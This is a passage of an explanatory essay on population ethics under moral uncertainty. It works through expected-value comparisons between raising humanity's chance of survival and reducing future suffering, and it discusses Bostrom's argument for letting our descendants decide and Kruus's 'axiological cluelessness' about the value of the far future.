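In the formula pH − S, adding one unit of happiness is worth only p, while removing one unit of suffering is worth one unit whatever p is. So doubt about whether happy lives count reduces the value of creating them, but not the value of preventing misery.

This can change the priorities even of someone who still favours survival. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and 1% of future lives will be bad. One project would raise the chance of survival to 90.1%, and another would reduce the suffering in the bad lives if we survive. For a convinced total utilitarian, the second project is better if it removes more than about 2.1% of that suffering. For someone with 20% credence in total utilitarianism and 80% in the non-offsetting view, it needs to remove only 0.33%.

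However, the theories agree only about projects that reduce suffering without preventing much happiness. A permanent ban on digital minds might prevent 99 good lives for every bad one. With 20% credence in total utilitarianism and the same welfare levels as before, the lost happiness would outweigh the suffering prevented. The theories are therefore much more likely to agree on protecting digital minds from suffering than on preventing them from existing.

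A total utilitarian may think work on s-risks is good but decline to fund it because they think other projects do more good per dollar. The case for a mixed portfolio therefore depends on what the projects can achieve as well as on moral uncertainty.

### Could we let our descendants decide?

If we don't know whether happy lives count, perhaps we should make sure that humanity survives long enough to find out, since extinction would end the inquiry. Rozendal discusses an argument of this kind by Nick Bostrom, who holds that deep uncertainty about our ultimate aims gives us reason to preserve our ability to recognise value and steer towards it.

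Rozendal's reply matches the one Brauner and Grosse-Holz give about space settlement: people able and willing to change course would probably have created a good future anyway. But the moral version of the argument adds something, because kind and capable people could still make a moral mistake. They might fill the galaxy with mostly happy people, discover that the happiness doesn't make up for the few miserable lives, and then stop creating lives that carry that risk. Suppose 5% of lives would otherwise be bad and that, if the non-offsetting view is true, our descendants have an even chance of discovering this early enough to prevent nearly all the bad lives. The credence needed to favour survival then falls from 26% to 15%. But an even chance seems very optimistic, since they would need to settle a question that has divided philosophers for decades and then act on the answer.

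Waiting for philosophers to agree isn't neutral either, because it leaves the risk of extinction unchanged, which is right according to some theories and wrong according to others. Rozendal notes that every known theory of population ethics has implications that many ethicists find unacceptable, so he doesn't expect agreement soon.

### What if we know almost nothing about the future's value?

All these calculations need an estimate of how much happiness and suffering the future will contain. In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus distinguishes two forms of ignorance about this. On the strong form, we are entirely ignorant of the future's net value thousands of years from now or later, and have no more reason to expect it to be good than bad. On the weak form, we know something, but so little that we should adjust our calculations for our ignorance.

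Kruus considers the strong form plausible and the weak form probable. He notes that some demographers advise against forecasting population more than about thirty years ahead, even though population depends on far fewer variables than the value of civilisation. He also cites Karl Popper's argument that the growth of knowledge shapes history and that nobody can predict future knowledge without already having it. Kruus concludes that on the strong form, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than some global health charities. On the weak form, its value depends heavily on how many people we expect to live.

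Greaves and MacAskill's smaller estimate shows why. A project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million saves the equivalent of a million future lives, if those lives are good. If the future instead has a 50.5% chance of being good and a 49.5% chance of being equally bad, that falls to the equivalent of 10,000. On their main estimate, which is ten billion times larger, the same adjustment still leaves the equivalent of a hundred trillion lives.

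Ignorance about the far future is a much bigger problem for someone who has any credence in a non-offsetting view. If a good future and an equally bad one have the same probability, expected happiness equals expected suffering, and the threshold for favouring survival is 100% credence that happy lives count. Even if the odds are 50.5 to 49.5 in favour of the good future, the threshold is 98%. A small doubt about whether happy lives count can therefore lead a total utilitarian who thinks she knows almost nothing about the far future to favour extinction.

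But assigning equal odds is itself a definite opinion. Someone who knows nothing about a coin may refuse to say that it is fair, and someone who knows nothing about the far future could refuse to choose any single probability between, say, 30% and 70% that it will be good. The calculation then supports no conclusion for or against survival, which seems to describe complete ignorance more accurately than an expected value of exactly zero.

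Rozendal worries about acting on such weak evidence. He imagines having an hour to choose a hospital ward for a friend. One ward cures its patients and the other tortures them, and the only clue to which is which is that a staff member in one of them is vegetarian. It seems strange that morality would require anyone to choose on that basis. Still, Rozendal thinks we should act on our best guess about the long-term future, though looking for better evidence may be the best use of our effort.

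Much useful work doesn't require guessing whether humanity's future will be good on balance. Preventing a million miserable lives is worth the same whether the rest of the future is wonderful or dreadful, as long as the work doesn't also prevent many happy ones. People doing this work still face Clifton's problem of telling whether a project will reduce suffering at all.
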